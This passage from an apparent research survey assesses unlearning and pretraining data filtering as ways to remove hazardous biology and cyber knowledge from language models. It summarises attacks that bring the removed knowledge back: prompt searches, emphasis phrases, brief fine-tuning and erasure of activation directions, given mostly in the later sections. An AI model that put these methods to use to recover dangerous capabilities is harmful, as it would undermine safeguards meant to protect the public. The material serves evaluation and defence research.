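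How robust an unlearned model seems depends as much on the attack as on the unlearning method. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compares unlearned models with one that never trained on the deleted text. Some unlearned models seemed robust when the attacker had only text that the developer wanted to keep, but returned most of the deleted content once the attacker also had some of the deleted text. Under some training settings, no model returned any deleted content, so those runs are not evidence of robustness.

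Some developers describe their results more modestly. In *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report strong forgetting on a WMDP task but acknowledge that other parts of the model may represent the same knowledge.

### Filtering the training data

For hazardous knowledge, the retraining baseline would be a model trained without any text on the subject. Retraining a large model after every discovery costs too much, but a developer can filter out the text from the start. Filtering out a whole subject at once also avoids a problem with differential privacy, which has difficulty hiding facts that appear in thousands of documents.

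O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text, with and without filtering. Their filter sends any document containing at least two keywords from a list to a small classifier, which decides whether the document concerns hazardous biology. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document with at least two keywords, which was 8.4% of the main training data.

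The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They scored no better than chance on the version of WMDP in which the model rates each answer separately.

The filtered models also resisted retraining much better than earlier defences, which had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The models still resisted after O'Brien and colleagues trained them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text related to the biosecurity questions. One earlier defence, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text, much as RMU does. It failed quickly even when the researchers retrained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, though the same retraining had no effect on the filtered models.

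The attack was small in absolute terms. It used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could easily continue for longer. Their models were also weak for their size, and the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model reached about 50% on the biosecurity questions.

Filtering may work better on larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes work by Rathi and Radford in which filtering reduced performance on the excluded subject more as models grew, up to 1.8 billion parameters. The paper also notes that developers have already filtered the training data for some models of DNA and proteins. One of them, Evo 2, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. Later training on such genomes improved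 some of the capabilities that the filter was meant to prevent. Without an unfiltered version of Evo 2 for comparison, nobody can tell how much the filter had reduced those capabilities.

Filtering matches the retraining baseline only if the filter finds every relevant document. *DETER* (2026) therefore combines filtering with extra training updates that push the model away from the excluded subject. It warns that documents the classifier misses stay in the ordinary training data, and that the classifier may miss the same kinds of documents when researchers use it to choose test data. Its experiments used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for hazardous knowledge, in models with up to about a billion parameters.

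Another approach is to confine the subject to a small set of weights during training, then delete those weights. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tests this on Spanish text and on Wikipedia's biology articles. One training run produces a full model for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. With ordinary filtering, a developer who wanted the full model would need to train the filtered one on the excluded text later. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) estimates that this extra training would be fairly efficient for a developer but still expensive for an attacker.

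An evaluator should also check what content a developer's filter targeted. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering the model's training data for harmful content, but the categories it lists are duplicates, sexual material and personal data. It leaves detection of other specific harms to future models.

### What a filtered model can still do

A model can use a fact it never learned if the user supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, each based on the summary of a scientific paper, and asked them with and without that summary in the prompt. With the summary, the models trained on filtered data did well. Circuit breaking often prevented a model from using the summary, so combining it with filtering helped. No defence withstood retraining and supplied text together. An attacker who already has the right document may not need the model much, although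 a model can still explain the document or combine it with others.

A model might also deduce a missing fact from others, which is the same problem as imputing gender from profession. Suppose a filter removes every statement that the WHO was founded in 1948 but leaves an article saying that the organisation turned 50 in 1998. The model can work out the year by subtraction. If the remaining knowledge determines the answer, the weights can't satisfy Deeb and Roger's condition. The developer would also have to remove the anniversary article, and perhaps the ability to subtract.

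Deeb and Roger kept deduction out of their test by choosing facts that don't help predict each other. O'Brien and colleagues tested small models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, on short factual questions. Neither experiment shows how much hazardous knowledge a more capable model could work out from ordinary science. An evaluator could test this by removing harmless facts that experts can derive from a textbook, leaving the textbook in, and giving the model time to reason.

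Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues report that models trained without toxic text did not consistently resist attempts to make them harmful. They suggest that rudeness and willingness to help with harmful requests don't depend on a few precise facts that a filter can remove.

### Three levels of access to a model

The strength of these defences depends on how an adversary reaches the model.

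| | Hosted model | Hosted fine-tuning | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions and supply documents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train the model on chosen text | No | If the company accepts the text | Yes |
| Read or change activations and weights | No | No | Yes |
| Company can monitor use or withdraw the model | Yes | Yes | No |

With a hosted model, the adversary can only write prompts. Li and colleagues ran an automated search for prompts that would make a 34-billion-parameter model answer hazardous questions. The search succeeded within 50 steps on the original model but failed after 2,500 steps on the unlearned one. But they tried only one question each from biology and cybersecurity, and Deeb and Roger report that people later got past RMU with hand-written prompts.

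*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports an attack that also changed only the prompt, by adding a phrase that emphasised words from the question. Averaged over six unlearning methods, this brought back about 51% of the forgotten answers about news articles and 31% of those about the Harry Potter books. On the WMDP questions, the figure was between 40% and 65% for five of the methods, but trying several phrases on a four-option question also raises the chance of getting a correct answer by luck. The attack used the original model to choose the words, which an outside attacker may not be able to do. Even so, the results show that unlearned knowledge can come back without any change to the weights.

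Hosted fine-tuning lets customers train a company's model on their own examples without receiving the weights. The company can inspect the examples, and Li and colleagues suggest that it could repeat the unlearning before letting the customer use the fine-tuned model. The evidence for this setting is less direct, because the retraining experiments didn't go through a company's service. But they show that an attacker may need very little text, since 60 samples were enough to reverse NPO.

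Screening customers' fine-tuning data for hazardous text may not be enough. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) finds that training RMU-style models on a little text from either biology or cybersecurity restores knowledge of both, while unrelated text restores neither. But in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, training on Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking. A company would therefore have to retest each customer's version after fine-tuning, whatever data it was trained on.

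An adversary with open weights has every option in the table. Linear erasure can itself be used as an attack. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which deleting certain directions from an unlearned model's activations raised its WMDP biology score to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. The edit apparently removed the disruption that unlearning had added and left the stored answers intact. If the original weights are also public, an attacker can use those instead, or compare the two versions to see what changed.

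The main remaining obstacle for an attacker may be finding good text to train on. O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone able to run 100 steps of retraining can probably run thousands, but that assembling an accurate collection of hazardous documents would take expertise and perhaps tens of thousands of dollars. They don't know how good the collection would have to be, and their own attack used a mild substitute.
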